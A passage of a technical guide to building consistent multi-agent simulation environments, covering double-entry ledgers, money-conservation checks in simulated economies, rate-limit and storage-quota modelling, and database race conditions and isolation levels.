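TigerBeetle stores only accounts and the transfers between them. In a report that its maker paid for, Kingsbury lists finance, inventory and ticketing among TigerBeetle's suitable uses. Each transfer has an identifier, the two accounts involved and a whole-number amount. Each account has four running sums: posted debits, posted credits, pending debits and pending credits. Here, a debit is an amount leaving the account, a credit is an amount entering it, and pending amounts are held.

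According to TigerBeetle's *Account*, all four sums must be zero when a user creates an account. The agents' opening money therefore has to come from somewhere, and an outside account can supply it. In TigerBeetle, the day in the shop would end like this:

| Account | Posted debits | Posted credits | Credits − debits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside (opening money) | $500.00 | $0.00 | −$500.00 |
| A | $12.50 | $300.00 | $287.50 |
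| B | $10.00 | $200.00 | $190.00 |
| Shop | $2.00 | $22.50 | $20.50 |
| Operator | $0.00 | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| Total | $524.50 | $524.50 | $0.00 |

The four accounts inside the simulation still hold $500 in total, and all the balances sum to zero when the outside account is included. TigerBeetle guarantees that total posted debits equal total posted credits, and makes the same guarantee for pending amounts.

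Storing separate totals for what an account has received and spent keeps information that a single balance would lose. As TigerBeetle points out, an account that has received and spent a million units has the same zero balance as one that has received and spent one. The totals show how much has passed through each account, which helps when checking an agent's claim that money did.

A general SQL database, which stores data in tables and can enforce rules about their rows, can follow most of the same design. This is enough for a basic ledger:

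```sql
CREATE TABLE accounts (
  ledger        TEXT,     -- 'USD', 'EUR', 'cola'
  id            TEXT,
  PRIMARY KEY (ledger, id)
);

CREATE TABLE transfers (
  id            TEXT PRIMARY KEY,
  ledger        TEXT NOT NULL,
  from_account  TEXT NOT NULL,
  to_account    TEXT NOT NULL,
  amount        BIGINT NOT NULL CHECK (amount > 0),
  CHECK (from_account <> to_account),
  FOREIGN KEY (ledger, from_account) REFERENCES accounts (ledger, id),
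  FOREIGN KEY (ledger, to_account)   REFERENCES accounts (ledger, id)
);
```

Each row records both accounts and one amount, so no row can create or destroy anything. The foreign keys require both accounts to exist on the same ledger, which prevents a transfer from turning dollars into cola. The author should also revoke the environment's permission to update or delete rows in the transfers table.

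Many ledgers use a different layout that makes conservation harder to enforce. *How to Scale a Ledger, Part II*, by the ledger software company Modern Treasury, describes a ledger made up of accounts, entries and transactions. A transaction groups several entries, each of which changes one account. This suits payments with more than two parties, such as a sale that also pays tax and a fee. But a rule that checks one row at a time cannot tell whether a transaction's entries add up to zero, so checking the group requires additional code.

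Overdrafts cause a similar difficulty in SQL, because a balance depends on many rows. The usual solution is to store each balance in the accounts table, require it to be at least zero, and update it in the same transaction that adds the transfer. The environment then has two records of the same money and must check that they agree. How well this works when agents act at the same time depends on the database's isolation level, which determines what a transaction can see of other transactions' effects.

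| Requirement | TigerBeetle | SQL database |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides of a transfer match | Built in | One row names both accounts |
| Past transfers cannot change | Built in | Author withdraws permission |
| No overdrafts | Author sets a flag on the account | Author stores and constrains a balance |
| Held amounts | Built in | Author adds them |
| Money and goods move together | Linked transfers | One transaction |
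| Orders, emails and product names | Need a second database | Same database |

For most simulated environments, the last row probably matters most. A purchase usually changes an order and sends a confirmation email as well as moving money, and an SQL database can do all of this in one transaction. With TigerBeetle, the environment's author has to keep two databases in agreement. TigerBeetle is faster, but agents are unlikely to need the speed. Kingsbury's example is a central bank exchange that handles hundreds of millions of transactions a day, whereas a run of the simulated town in Pokhara involved about 28,000 tool calls. TigerBeetle makes more sense if the author does not trust the rest of the environment's code to follow the rules.

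### How the town economy checked its accounts

Regmi and colleagues recorded every transaction in their simulated town, where agents could work at, own or buy from 762 businesses. Most of the 91 runs they analysed lasted two simulated weeks. Four lasted 12 weeks and one lasted 26, so there is much less evidence about how the economy behaves over longer periods.

A ledger should let outside accounts both send and receive money. For example, the paper describes the town's government account as a sink, through which money leaves the economy. But the account also paid 20 agents grants of 5,000 rupees each, which added 100,000 rupees to the economy.

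Two programs checked each run. One, part of the simulation platform, did so as soon as the run finished. The other, written in a different programming language, recalculated the results from exported files, so a bug in either program's arithmetic would probably make their results disagree. The second program's most demanding test compared each agent's change in wealth with that agent's own transactions. But both programs relied on the platform's records, so if the platform had charged an agent the wrong price and recorded that price, neither would have detected the error.

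All 91 runs passed 17 of the second program's 19 checks, including the comparison with agents' transactions. One of the other two checks concerned a count of the text the language models had processed. The other compared two calculations of the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, and only 28 runs passed it. The platform had calculated its figure from the state of the simulated world at the time of export, and another run had sometimes changed that world by then. The error was only about 0.001, and the researchers did not use this figure in their analysis. Still, balances should be calculated from a run's own records to avoid such errors.

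The researchers also report that "total money" matched the sum of the agents' wallets and bank accounts all 41,328 times they recorded it. This is limited evidence that money was conserved, because the total leaves out money held by businesses and so falls whenever an agent buys something from one. If an agent paid 500 rupees and the café received only 400, the agents' balances would still match the total, and the agent's own transactions would still explain its loss. A full test would add the balances of the businesses and the two outside accounts and check that the sum never changed. The researchers have released the transaction records but not the simulator, so others could look for such errors in the data but could not rerun the simulation.

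A ledger is especially useful for following money through an economy. With many tourists instead of few, average business revenue rose by 1,047,637 rupees, from 289,370 to 1,337,007. Tourist spending rose by 1,045,994 rupees. If tourists spent all of that extra money at businesses, it accounts for almost the entire increase in revenue, and the agents' own purchases barely changed. Wages rose only slightly, from 260,389 to 267,459 rupees.

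Regmi and colleagues also credit conservation for their breakdown of the 4.62-fold rise in revenue into 1.50 times as many active businesses and 3.07 times as much revenue per business. This result depends less on conservation, because total revenue equals the number of businesses times their average revenue in any data set. Conservation does make it more credible that someone actually paid the revenue.

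### Two economies with missing payers

Regmi and colleagues claim that the two simulations most similar to theirs, EconAgent and EconSimulacra, do not conserve money at the level of individual transactions. A transaction-flow matrix makes conservation easy to check. It has a column for each group that can hold money and a row for each kind of payment. Every row must add up to zero because each payment by one group is received by another.

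In Li, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *EconAgent*, 100 agents decide each month whether to work and how much of their money to spend. Suppose that in one month they earn $1,000 in wages, spend $800, pay $150 in tax, get the $150 back as equal shares, and receive $10 in interest. A complete matrix would look like this:

| Payment | Households | Firms | Government | Bank | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
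| Wages | +$1,000 | −$1,000 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Purchases | −$800 | +$800 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Taxes | −$150 | $0 | +$150 | $0 | $0 |
| Shared tax revenue | +$150 | $0 | −$150 | $0 | $0 |
| Interest | +$10 | $0 | $0 | −$10 | $0 |
| Change in money | +$210 | −$200 | $0 | −$10 | $0 |

EconAgent has no accounts for the firms or the bank. Its equations add wages and a percentage in interest to an agent's savings without taking the money from an employer or the bank. Li and colleagues state that they left firms for future work. Only the two tax rows balance, so the economy in this example would gain $210 that no account paid out, and the claim is correct for EconAgent.

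EconAgent does keep a consistent count of goods. Each month's production adds to a common stock, each purchase reduces it, and nobody can buy more than remains. Its main results concern prices, unemployment and growth, and the missing accounts do not by themselves make those results wrong. But without those accounts, firms can never run out of money to pay wages. A column for firms would show the $200 monthly loss, and the author would have to decide who was financing it.

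The evidence on whether EconSimulacra conserves money and goods is mixed. *EconSimulacra* (Hashimoto, Kaneko and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 30 households, a restaurant and a shop, but does not discuss whether money is conserved. In the software's documentation, *Architecture Overview* says that every order names two agents, an item, a quantity and a price. *Events* describes a consumption tax that moves money from the buyer to the government. It also describes a salary that agents receive at regular intervals, but names no payer. Goods can arrive in the same way, with no supplier.

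The claim seems right for salaries in EconSimulacra, but nothing in the documentation suggests that an ordinary sale creates or destroys money. An author using the software could add an employer account to pay the salaries. To check the goods, the author could use a function in EconSimulacra's *Environment* that returns the total amount of any item. After each step, the total amount of rice should equal the previous total plus deliveries minus what the agents ate. The software accepts fractional quantities, so the author should restrict them to whole units first.

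### Stock-flow consistent models

Economists developed these matrices long before anyone simulated an economy with language models. They call a model stock-flow consistent if every payment comes from one account and goes to another, and the payments fully explain how each balance changes. The best-known description of the method is Wynne Godley and Marc Lavoie's 2007 textbook on monetary economics. Godley and Lavoie reverse the signs in the bottom row so that every column adds up to zero, as every row does.

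Godley and Lavoie mostly modelled whole sectors, such as all households together. Agent-based models apply the same accounting to individual households and firms. The *Eurace@Unibi Model v1.0 User Manual* (Dawid, Gemkow and colleagues, 2011) covers stock-flow consistency and each agent type's balance sheet before it describes any market. In 2016, Alessandro Caiani and co-authors proposed a benchmark model that combined the two approaches.

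These models also track debts, which a simulated shop needs once it sells on credit. Suppose A takes five drinks today and agrees to pay $12.50 next week. The drinks move but no money does, so without another record A appears to have received them for free. The author can add a ledger for debts, in which the shop has +$12.50 and A has −$12.50. When A pays, one transfer moves the money and another returns both debt balances to zero. If A never pays, the debt stays on record, and either agent can look it up.

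## Modelling rate limits and storage quotas

Adding up a ledger's transfers in any order gives the bank balance, but the amount left under a rate limit also depends on when agents made their requests. With storage, agents can measure the space that files take up, and on real systems the measurement often differs from the recorded figure for ordinary reasons.

### Refilling a shared allowance

Many services enforce rate limits with a token bucket, a counter that refills at a steady rate up to a fixed capacity. Each request removes one or more tokens. These are permits to make requests, not the pieces of text that language models process, which are also called tokens. After a request, the bucket holds:

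tokens = min(capacity, previous tokens + refill rate × elapsed time) − cost

If a request would take the remaining allowance below zero, the service rejects it and usually deducts nothing. OpenAI's *Rate limits* describes an exception in which unsuccessful requests also count towards the per-minute limit.

Suppose that agents A, B and C share a bucket of 60 tokens that refills at one per second:

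| Second | Event | Tokens before | Tokens after | Bucket full again at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A takes 30 | 60 | 30 | Second 30 |
| 5 | B takes 20 | 35 | 15 | Second 50 |
| 10 | C checks the allowance | 20 | 20 | Second 50 |

C must see 20 tokens, although it has spent nothing. (If the check itself counts as a request, C should see 19.) An environment that gave each agent its own bucket would show C 60. A could tell that this was wrong, because A's request left 30 tokens and ten seconds can add at most 10. Any two readings of a shared bucket should satisfy:

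later reading ≤ min(capacity, earlier reading + refill rate × time between readings)

A lower reading only means someone else has used tokens, but a higher one is an error unless the service has raised the limit or returned tokens.

The last column of the table, which shows when the bucket will be full, allows a stricter check. Waiting does not change this time, but spending delays it. When B spent 20 tokens, it moved from second 30 to second 50. Agents that know this time at the start and end of a period can multiply the delay by the refill rate to find the total that all agents spent. This works like a conservation rule as long as the bucket does not fill up during the period.

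Once the bucket is full, further refill is lost. If no agent had taken any tokens until second 10 and one had then taken 50, only 10 would have remained instead of 20. The environment therefore has to record the time of each request as well as the number of tokens it takes. It can store the token count and the time of the last change, and apply the formula whenever an agent makes a request or checks the allowance, without logging every second of refill.

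### Fixed and sliding windows

Some services count requests over a period instead. A fixed window starts a new count at set times, such as the start of each minute. A sliding window counts the requests made in the past 60 seconds, whenever those began. With a limit of 60 per minute and the same requests from A and B, the three methods would show these allowances:

| Second | Token bucket | Fixed window | Sliding window |
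|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| 50 | 60 | 10 | 10 |
| 60 | 60 | 60 | 40 |
| 65 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

These methods also allow different bursts. With a fixed window, agents can make 60 requests in the last second of one minute and 60 more in the first second of the next. A sliding window never accepts more than 60 in any 60 seconds. A full token bucket accepts 60 at once and another 60 over the following minute, as tokens return. An environment with an advertised limit of "60 requests per minute" could use any of these methods, but its documentation, headers and rejections must all follow the same one.

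A service may combine several limits, and a request has to satisfy all of them. Anthropic's *Rate limits* describes a token bucket for requests and text tokens, together with a monthly spending cap that works like a fixed window. An organisation that reaches the cap can't use the service again until midnight UTC on the first day of the next month, unless it gets a higher limit sooner. *RateLimit header fields for HTTP* (Polli, Martinez and Miller, 2026) gives an example with a daily quota of 5,000 and an hourly quota of 1,000. A client that has used 4,900 units in 14 hours has only 100 left for the day, even at the start of a new hour.

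### Which agents share a limit

Anthropic sets its limits for a whole organisation, so agents that use different keys from the same organisation share one allowance. An administrator can also cap each workspace, a subdivision of the organisation. If the organisation may use 40,000 input tokens per minute and one workspace has a cap of 30,000, the other workspaces can always use 10,000 between them, plus whatever the capped workspace leaves unused.

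Other providers draw the boundaries differently. OpenAI sets limits for organisations and projects but not for individual users, while Mistral AI sets them for workspaces, according to its *Usage limits*. Limits can also depend on the model. At Anthropic, agents using Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 share one limit, but an agent using Opus 5 has a separate one. An environment that imitates a particular service needs to copy these boundaries first, and then the size of each limit.

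Some tests are designed to study how agents handle a shared limit. In *Worse Together* (2026), the agents of 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight budget of API tokens that was too small for all their jobs. The agents had to decide whose work mattered most, and in larger teams a smaller proportion of them acted at all. If the environment had accidentally given each agent its own copy of the budget, the agents would have had less reason to set priorities, which would have changed what the test measured.

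### What agents can compare

Services report quotas in several places, and each gives agents something to check:

| Source | What should agree | Ordinary reasons for a difference |
|---|---|---|
| Remaining-quota headers | A later reading is no higher than an earlier one plus the refill | Rounding, or agents in different workspaces |
| Reset times | A token bucket's full-again time moves only when someone spends | Separate limits for requests and text tokens |
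| Rejection codes | The rejected request would have exceeded the stated limit | Limits on sudden increases in use |
| Usage dashboards | The total matches the requests that agents sent | Delays, or text that does not count |
| Other agents' reports | Their requests explain the fall in the allowance | People or programs that use the same quota |

Rate-limit headers are lines of data that accompany each response, and an agent that sends requests from a command line can read them directly. Polli and his co-authors propose standard headers in a working draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. One of their examples, for a quota of 100 requests per minute, is `a=99;w=50`, which means that the client can send at most 99 requests in the next 50 seconds. The names are not settled, and the 2022 version (Polli and Martinez, 2022) used separate fields for the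 limit, the remaining quota and the reset time. Anthropic and OpenAI use their own names, so an environment should copy the headers of the service it imitates.

The draft also explains why agents should not expect the quota figures from every real service to add up exactly. A positive remaining quota does not guarantee that the next request will succeed, and a service may accept a request when the quota reads zero. In one example, a client that has made 40 requests sees 60 remaining. Two seconds later, after one more request, it sees 20, because the server is short of capacity and has lowered the figure. Polli and colleagues also warn that the difference between two readings is unreliable when several requests arrive at once. Their optional `c` value partly solves this by giving how much quota the client's own request used.

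Services may also round their figures. Anthropic rounds the number of tokens remaining to the nearest thousand, so two agents that use 400 tokens each may see no change, and the difference between two readings can be off by up to 1,000. For most models, text cached from an earlier request does not count towards the input limit. If the limit is 2 million tokens per minute and 80% of input comes from the cache, an organisation can process 10 million tokens per minute, and agents that added up everything they sent would get five times the amount that counts towards the limit.

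Copying sample values from documentation can introduce errors. OpenAI gives examples of three limits and their reset times:

| Sample limit | Remaining | Stated reset | Time to refill at the per-minute rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 requests | 59 | 1 second | 1 second |
| 60,000 project tokens | 57,000 | 3 seconds | 3 seconds |
| 150,000 tokens | 149,984 | 6 minutes | 0.0064 seconds |

If all three are per-minute limits, the last row does not fit a token bucket. This is harmless in the documentation, where the values only illustrate the format, but an agent that received them from a tool could do the same calculation and find the discrepancy.

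Rejections need similar care because one code can have several meanings. Anthropic returns code 429 when an organisation exceeds its rate limit, when its use rises too sharply, and when it reaches the monthly spending cap. A more specific code in the message distinguishes the last two from an ordinary rate limit. A response about the monthly cap never includes a waiting time in its `retry-after` header, so a simulator that returned a 30-second wait would be wrong. Some messages also include the limit, current usage and requested amount. A post on OpenAI's forum, *Multiple Apps with Separate API Keys Under One OpenAI Account*, reproduces an error that reads "Limit 1, Used 1, Requested 1" and gives a waiting time of one minute. An environment that prints such a message must take all of its numbers from the same bucket.

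### One clock for all agents

The token-bucket formula only works if every agent's elapsed time comes from the same clock. Suppose that each agent has its own clock, which moves forward five seconds whenever that agent calls a tool. After B's request at second 5, the bucket holds 15 tokens. A is busy and reaches second 45 on its clock, while C has only reached second 10. A checks the allowance and sees 15 + 40 = 55 tokens. C then checks it, with one of these results:

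- If the environment uses C's clock, the elapsed time since A's check is −35 seconds, and C sees 20 tokens. The allowance has dropped by 35 although nobody spent anything.
- If the environment treats negative time as zero, C sees 55 tokens at second 10, when at most 20 could have been available.
- If the environment adds each agent's elapsed time to the bucket separately, three agents that each wait ten seconds add 30 tokens instead of 10, which triples the refill rate.

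Sharing one clock fixes these errors, but an environment can still move that clock too fast. If every request advances it by five seconds, each request uses one token and restores five, so the agents can never run out. Adding agents would also make time pass faster. Giving each call a start and end time on a common timeline solves both problems. When A, B and C each begin a five-second call at second 10, all three calls end at second 15 and the bucket gains 5 tokens, not 15.

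*Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark whose environment can host one or more agents, has a single time manager. It queues events in time order and logs each one with a timestamp. *SimWorld* (2025), a simulator of physical and social settings, has two modes. In one, agents act whenever they are ready, and the simulator processes their actions every 0.1 seconds by default. In the other, the simulator waits for every agent to submit an action before moving to the next step.

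Letting an agent decide when to advance simulated time is simpler but harder to use with several agents. In *FutureSim* (2026), which tests forecasts of world events, an agent calls `next_day` to advance the simulation. If several agents had that tool and shared a daily quota, one agent's call could reset the quota while the others were still working. The environment could avoid this by waiting until every agent had called `next_day`.

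Agents may also see the time outside the quota system. Anthropic's headers give the reset as a date and time, which an agent with a command line can compare with the computer's clock or file timestamps. *SCLATE* (2026), an environment for agents that learn over long periods, uses libfaketime to make the computer report simulated time to its software. The simulated clock runs at normal speed while an agent is busy, so that time does not skip ahead during a tool call.

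If three agents on a shared simulated clock are told at the same time to wait five seconds, all three will retry at the same moment. *HiveMind* (2026), a scheduler for agents that share an API key, addresses this problem on real services, where independent retries can worsen the overload that caused the rejections. Designers of the environment should therefore expect bursts of requests at reset times and not treat them as a clock fault.

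### Measuring storage

On a Linux computer, an agent can use two standard commands to check that used and free space add up to the capacity. `df` reports the used and available space for a whole file system, and `du` adds up the files in a directory. The results often differ because some of the space belongs to files that `du` can't find:

- When someone deletes a file that a program still has open, `du` stops counting it, but the space stays in use until the program closes the file.
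- A snapshot, which preserves the files as they were at an earlier time, can keep deleted data on the disk.
- The file system may reserve some blocks for the administrator, so ordinary users can't fill the disk completely.

Suppose that A, B and C share a 100 GB file system, of which 5 GB is reserved. They have written 40, 25 and 15 GB. B then deletes a new 10 GB log that a program still has open, and A deletes 20 GB of files that last night's snapshot preserves:

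| Step | Visible files | Deleted but open | Only in snapshot | Reserved | Available |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agents have written their files | 80 GB | 0 GB | 0 GB | 5 GB | 15 GB |
| B deletes the open log | 70 GB | 10 GB | 0 GB | 5 GB | 15 GB |
| A deletes its old files | 50 GB | 10 GB | 20 GB | 5 GB | 15 GB |
| The program closes the log | 50 GB | 0 GB | 20 GB | 5 GB | 25 GB |
| The snapshot expires | 50 GB | 0 GB | 0 GB | 5 GB | 45 GB |

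Every row adds up to 100 GB. After A's deletion, the agents' own files take up 50 GB but only 15 GB is available, so agents that compared just those two figures would find 35 GB missing. The environment can keep the totals consistent by treating each column as a location in the ledger, so that a deletion moves space from one column to another. It should also let agents find out where the missing space went, for example through commands that list open files and snapshots. If it has no snapshots or open files to show, it should free the space as soon as an agent deletes something.

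A compressed file has two sizes. For example, 20 GB of text might take up only 6 GB on disk, so the visible sizes of all files can add up to more than the disk's capacity. The environment has to store both sizes and count the compressed one against the quota, if that is what the real system does. Mixing units can cause a similar mismatch. A quota of 100 GB is 93.1 GiB, because a gigabyte is a billion bytes and a gibibyte is 1,073,741,824.

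Delayed accounting is another ordinary reason for reported usage to differ from actual usage. A storage dashboard that updates hourly may show 80 GB after the agents have reduced their use to 50 GB. Even an outdated figure should match actual usage at some earlier time, and the dashboard should show when it was measured.

### How Kubernetes checks storage requests

Kubernetes is a widely used system for running programs on a cluster of computers. Its *Resource Quotas* page explains that an administrator can limit the total storage that a namespace, such as one team's part of the cluster, may request. The quota counts the size of each requested volume, whether or not anyone has written data to it. If agents A, B and C request volumes of 40, 30 and 20 GB under a 100 GB quota, Kubernetes shows 90 GB used even while all three volumes are empty. It would reject a further request for 20 GB with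 code 403 and a message identifying the limit that the request would have broken.

Reducing a quota does not affect existing volumes. If a namespace is using 90 GB and the administrator lowers its quota to 80 GB, it can correctly show 90 GB used out of 80. The rule "use ≤ quota" therefore applies only when someone makes a request.

Kubernetes' early design document *Admission control plugin* describes how the system keeps the storage total correct when requests arrive together. Before accepting a request, Kubernetes reads the current total and checks whether the new volume would fit. It then updates the total with a compare-and-swap, which succeeds only if the record has not changed since it was read. If two requests for 10 GB are both checked against a total of 90 GB, only the first update to 100 GB succeeds.

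A separate controller recalculates use from the resources that exist and corrects the total if it differs. Only the controller records the effect of a deletion, because the part that checks requests can't be sure that a deletion succeeded. After B deletes its 30 GB volume, the quota may therefore still show 90 GB for a while, although the remaining volumes add up to 60 GB. The same mismatch can occur when the system adds a volume to the total and then fails to create it, as an early Kubernetes proposal describes.

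In both cases the recorded use is temporarily too high, which may block a valid request but does not let the namespace exceed its quota. A simulated quota that recorded too little use would be harder to explain. The environment can reproduce the delay by keeping an exact private total and showing agents a total that it updates later.

### Limits enforced by several servers

In the Kubernetes design document, every request in a namespace has to update the same record, which is a deliberate bottleneck. A service with servers in many places may avoid this by letting each server decide whether to allow a request based on an estimate of total use. Raghavan, Vishwanath and colleagues (2007) studied this problem for network traffic in *Cloud Control with Distributed Rate Limiting*. If ten sites share a total limit of 100 megabits per second (Mbps) but each enforces it without communicating, together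 they can carry 1,000 Mbps. Fixed shares of 10 Mbps would prevent this, but a busy site could not use what a quiet one left over.

In their designs, each server measures its own traffic and regularly sends updates to a few others. One design then discards packets at random with this probability:

probability of discarding a packet = (total demand − limit) ÷ total demand

If total demand is 12.5 Mbps and the limit is 10 Mbps, each server drops 20% of its packets, which brings the expected total down to the limit. Another design gives each server a token bucket and adjusts the bucket's rate according to demand at the other servers.

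In tests on two servers with a joint limit of 10 Mbps, all the designs kept to the limit over one-second intervals. The random-discard design exceeded it in shorter bursts, while the one with adjustable buckets closely matched a single central limiter. No such system can be both perfectly accurate and immediately responsive, because a server can't react to demand elsewhere until information about that demand reaches it.

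The same delay explains how clients of an API could exceed a quota. Suppose that three servers each have a copy of the shared bucket, and all three copies show 20 tokens at second 10. If A, B and C each spend 20 at that moment through different servers, the service accepts 60 requests, 40 more than it should. In general, if each of N servers shows R tokens and none has heard from the others, the overshoot can reach:

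(N − 1) × R

plus any tokens that each server adds before the next update. Agents might also see the remaining quota rise and fall as their requests reach different servers.

Once the servers exchange updates, they should count the extra 40 requests. If they carry the excess forward, the true balance is −40, and the allowance should read zero for the next 40 seconds. The long-run average then stays at one request per second. If a group of agents can exceed the limit minute after minute, either the service does not carry the excess forward or the simulation has a fault.

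Raghavan and colleagues measured network traffic, so their results do not show how far requests exceed real API limits. An environment that runs on one machine can avoid modelling this overshoot by using a single exact bucket, which also realistically models a service that checks every request in one place.

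## Preventing errors when agents act at the same time

Agents can interfere with one another even when all shared state is on one machine. A payment tool usually reads a balance, checks it, calculates a new balance and writes it back, and another agent's call can run between any two of these steps.

*Position* (Yang, Li et al., 2026) argues that many failures that look like poor communication between agents are really races of this kind. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang et al., 2026) tested agents on ten workloads where they competed for the same state. Without coordination, the agents passed only 13% of trials. Every workload involved conflicts, so the figure doesn't show how often agents would collide in an ordinary simulation. Other benchmarks are little help because they don't test shared state under heavy competition, as *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) points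 out.

### Four races

In a lost update, two agents start from the same balance and the second result overwrites the first. Suppose that an account holds $100, and that A pays $60 while B pays $30:

| Step | A's payment | B's payment | Stored balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads $100 | | $100 |
| 2 | | Reads $100 | $100 |
| 3 | Writes 100 − 60 = $40 | | $40 |
| 4 | | Writes 100 − 30 = $70 | $70 |

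The recipients have $90 but the account has lost only $30, so the environment has created $60. The same race destroys money when agents make deposits. *A Critique of ANSI SQL Isolation Levels* (Berenson, Bernstein and colleagues, 1995) gives an example in which adding 20 and 30 to a value of 100 leaves 130 instead of 150.

An environment can avoid lost updates by subtracting each payment from the current balance in one indivisible step, but this can still break a limit. If A wants to pay $60 and B $70 from the same $100, both payments can pass a check that $100 is enough before either is subtracted. The account then ends at −$30, even though the recipients gained exactly what it lost. *Hermitage* (Kleppmann, 2014) mentions a Bitcoin exchange that nearly went bankrupt because an attacker got past its balance check by making many withdrawals at once.

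Read skew affects only what an observer sees. Suppose two accounts hold $50 each and A moves $40 from the first to the second. C reads the first account before the transfer and sees $50, then reads the second after it and sees $90. C calculates a total of $140, although there was never more than $100. Reading the accounts in the opposite order would have given $50 and $10, a total of $60.

Write skew can break a rule that covers two accounts. Some banks let one account go below zero as long as a customer's accounts add up to at least zero. Suppose two such accounts hold $60 each. Agents A and B each check that the joint balance of $120 covers a $100 withdrawal, and then A withdraws from the first account and B from the second. Both accounts end at −$40, for a joint balance of −$80. Neither agent overwrote the other's data, so a check for overwritten data would not detect the error.

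Lyu and colleagues recorded a case with the same structure on a Kubernetes cluster. One agent had to find and repair every service running a faulty version of its software. Another had to create a trial copy of one service, using the version that service was running. The first agent listed the services before the copy existed, and the second read the version before the first had repaired it. Both reported success, but the new copy was running the faulty version. If either agent had finished before the other started, the copy would have run the correct version.

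These races do different amounts of harm:

| Race | Conservation rule | Limit rule | Lasting effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost update | Fails: $60 created | Holds | The total stays wrong until someone corrects it |
| Broken limit | Holds | Fails: −$30 | The account is overdrawn until someone pays in |
| Write skew | Holds | Fails: −$80 jointly | The accounts are overdrawn until someone pays in |
| Read skew | Holds | Holds | None, unless the observer acts on the $140 |

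A lost update is the most serious error because it can create money, which is worse for a bank than an overdraft it could choose to allow. Read skew leaves the accounts correct, but C may tell other agents about the $140 or promise to spend it. A tool that stores C's total in a report would make the error permanent.

### Which isolation levels prevent them

A database's isolation level determines which races can occur between transactions. Three levels matter most for a simulation:

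- Read committed shows a transaction only changes that other transactions have committed, which means finished and saved. Two reads in the same transaction may come from different moments.
- Snapshot isolation gives each transaction a fixed picture of the committed data, typically from the moment it starts. If another transaction has since committed a change to something that this one also wants to change, this one must abort, which undoes all its work.
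- Serializable isolation guarantees the same result as running the transactions one at a time in some order.

Berenson and colleagues classify lost updates, read skew and write skew by level. The results for broken limits follow from the same definitions:

| Race | Read committed | Snapshot isolation | Serializable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost update | Possible | Prevented | Prevented |
| Broken limit, with the balance stored in one row | Possible | Prevented | Prevented |
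| Broken limit, with the balance added up from transfers | Possible | Possible | Prevented |
| Read skew | Possible | Prevented | Prevented |
| Write skew | Possible | Possible | Prevented |

The third row matters for anyone who computes balances from a double-entry ledger. Two concurrent payments add different rows to the list of transfers, so snapshot isolation finds no conflict and commits both. Berenson and colleagues describe the same problem with a list of tasks whose total may not exceed eight hours. If the total is seven hours, two transactions can each add a one-hour task and bring it to nine.

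The table covers the case where a check and the payment that depends on it run in one transaction. If an agent checks the balance with one tool call and pays with another, these are separate transactions, and the balance can reach −$30 even under serializable isolation. The payment tool therefore has to recheck the balance in the same transaction as the payment. For the same reason, C can see $140 at any isolation level if it reads the two accounts in separate calls. A tool that returns both balances from one transaction prevents this.

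The same isolation level name can mean different things in different databases. Kleppmann tested PostgreSQL, MySQL, Oracle and Microsoft SQL Server, and found that read committed gave the same protection in all four. But "repeatable read" differed in each of the three products that offered it, and Oracle's "serializable" was snapshot isolation, which permits write skew. He also found that none of the four would have stopped the Bitcoin exchange's overspending with its default settings. Fekete, Liarokapis and colleagues report in *Making Snapshot Isolation Serializable* that every major product defaulted to a level weaker than serializable. These findings are old, so an author should run the four races against the version and settings that the simulation will use.

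Snapshot isolation can also produce a strange result for a transaction that only reads. Fekete, O'Neil and O'Neil (2004) described this in *A Read-Only Transaction Anomaly Under Snapshot Isolation*. Suppose that a current account and a savings account are both empty, and that the bank charges a $1 fee for any withdrawal that takes their joint balance below zero:

| Step | Event | Current account | Savings account |
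|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A starts to withdraw $10 and sees two empty accounts | $0 | $0 |
| 2 | B deposits $20 in savings | $0 | $20 |
| 3 | C reads both accounts | $0 | $20 |
| 4 | A's withdrawal commits, with the fee | −$11 | $20 |

C saw the deposit but not the withdrawal, so to C the deposit came first. But with $20 in savings, a $10 withdrawal should not have led to a fee. Brooker (2025), in *What Fekete's Anomaly Can Teach Us About Isolation*, asks whether this is just an elaborate kind of write skew. In this example at least, the two transactions that change money are consistent with each other, because the withdrawal could have come before the deposit, and only C's reading conflicts with that order.

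Serializable isolation also prevents this anomaly. Developers using snapshot databases once had to add artificial locks or conflicts to their own code to get the same protection. *Serializable Isolation for Snapshot Databases* (Cahill, Röhm and Fekete, 2008) showed how to modify the database instead.

### Agents that tell each other what they did

Serializable isolation is still not enough when agents communicate. Suppose the shared account holds $100. A pays $60, receives a receipt and sends B the message "I've paid, so there should be $40 left." B then checks the account and still sees $100.

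Serializable isolation allows this because it only requires the results to match some order of the transactions, not necessarily the order in which they happened. A's receipt and B's $100 both match the order "B checks, then A pays", even though A paid first. Sending messages through the same database would not help, since the database could still place B's balance check before A's payment.

Strict serializability also requires that if one transaction finishes before another starts, it comes first in the order. A's payment finished before B checked the account, so B must see $40, or whatever remains after any later transactions.

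Snapshot isolation has the same weakness as ordinary serializable isolation. According to Jepsen's *Snapshot Isolation*, a reference page from a group that tests databases, B may miss a change that A has already completed, and an agent may even miss its own earlier change. The definition would allow a database to answer every query as if no change had ever been made. Most real databases do not behave this way, and some offer versions that respect real-time order.

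In a simulation, the cause is more likely to be a cache, which keeps recent answers to save time, or a second copy of the database that receives updates late. An author can avoid the problem by following three rules:

1. **Read from the main copy.** Every tool that shows shared state should query the same database that records payments.
2. **Confirm after committing.** The environment should send A its receipt only after the payment has committed. Otherwise, A can tell B about a payment that B can't yet see.
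3. **Use the same order for timestamps.** If the statement dates A's payment to 10:05, B should not have a reading of $40 from 10:03.

Under strict serializability, a balance can still change after an agent reads it. B may see $40 and start planning a $30 purchase while C spends $20, leaving $20. The $40 is then a stale read, a value that was correct when B read it but has since changed. The payment tool should reject B's purchase, and B can find out why from the account's statement.

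### Ways to prevent races

An author can prevent races in several ways, and can combine them:

| Method | What it prevents | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Single writer | All four races, if related reads and writes share a turn | A slow call delays every other call |
| Row locks | All four races, if a transaction locks everything it relies on | Waiting and deadlocks |
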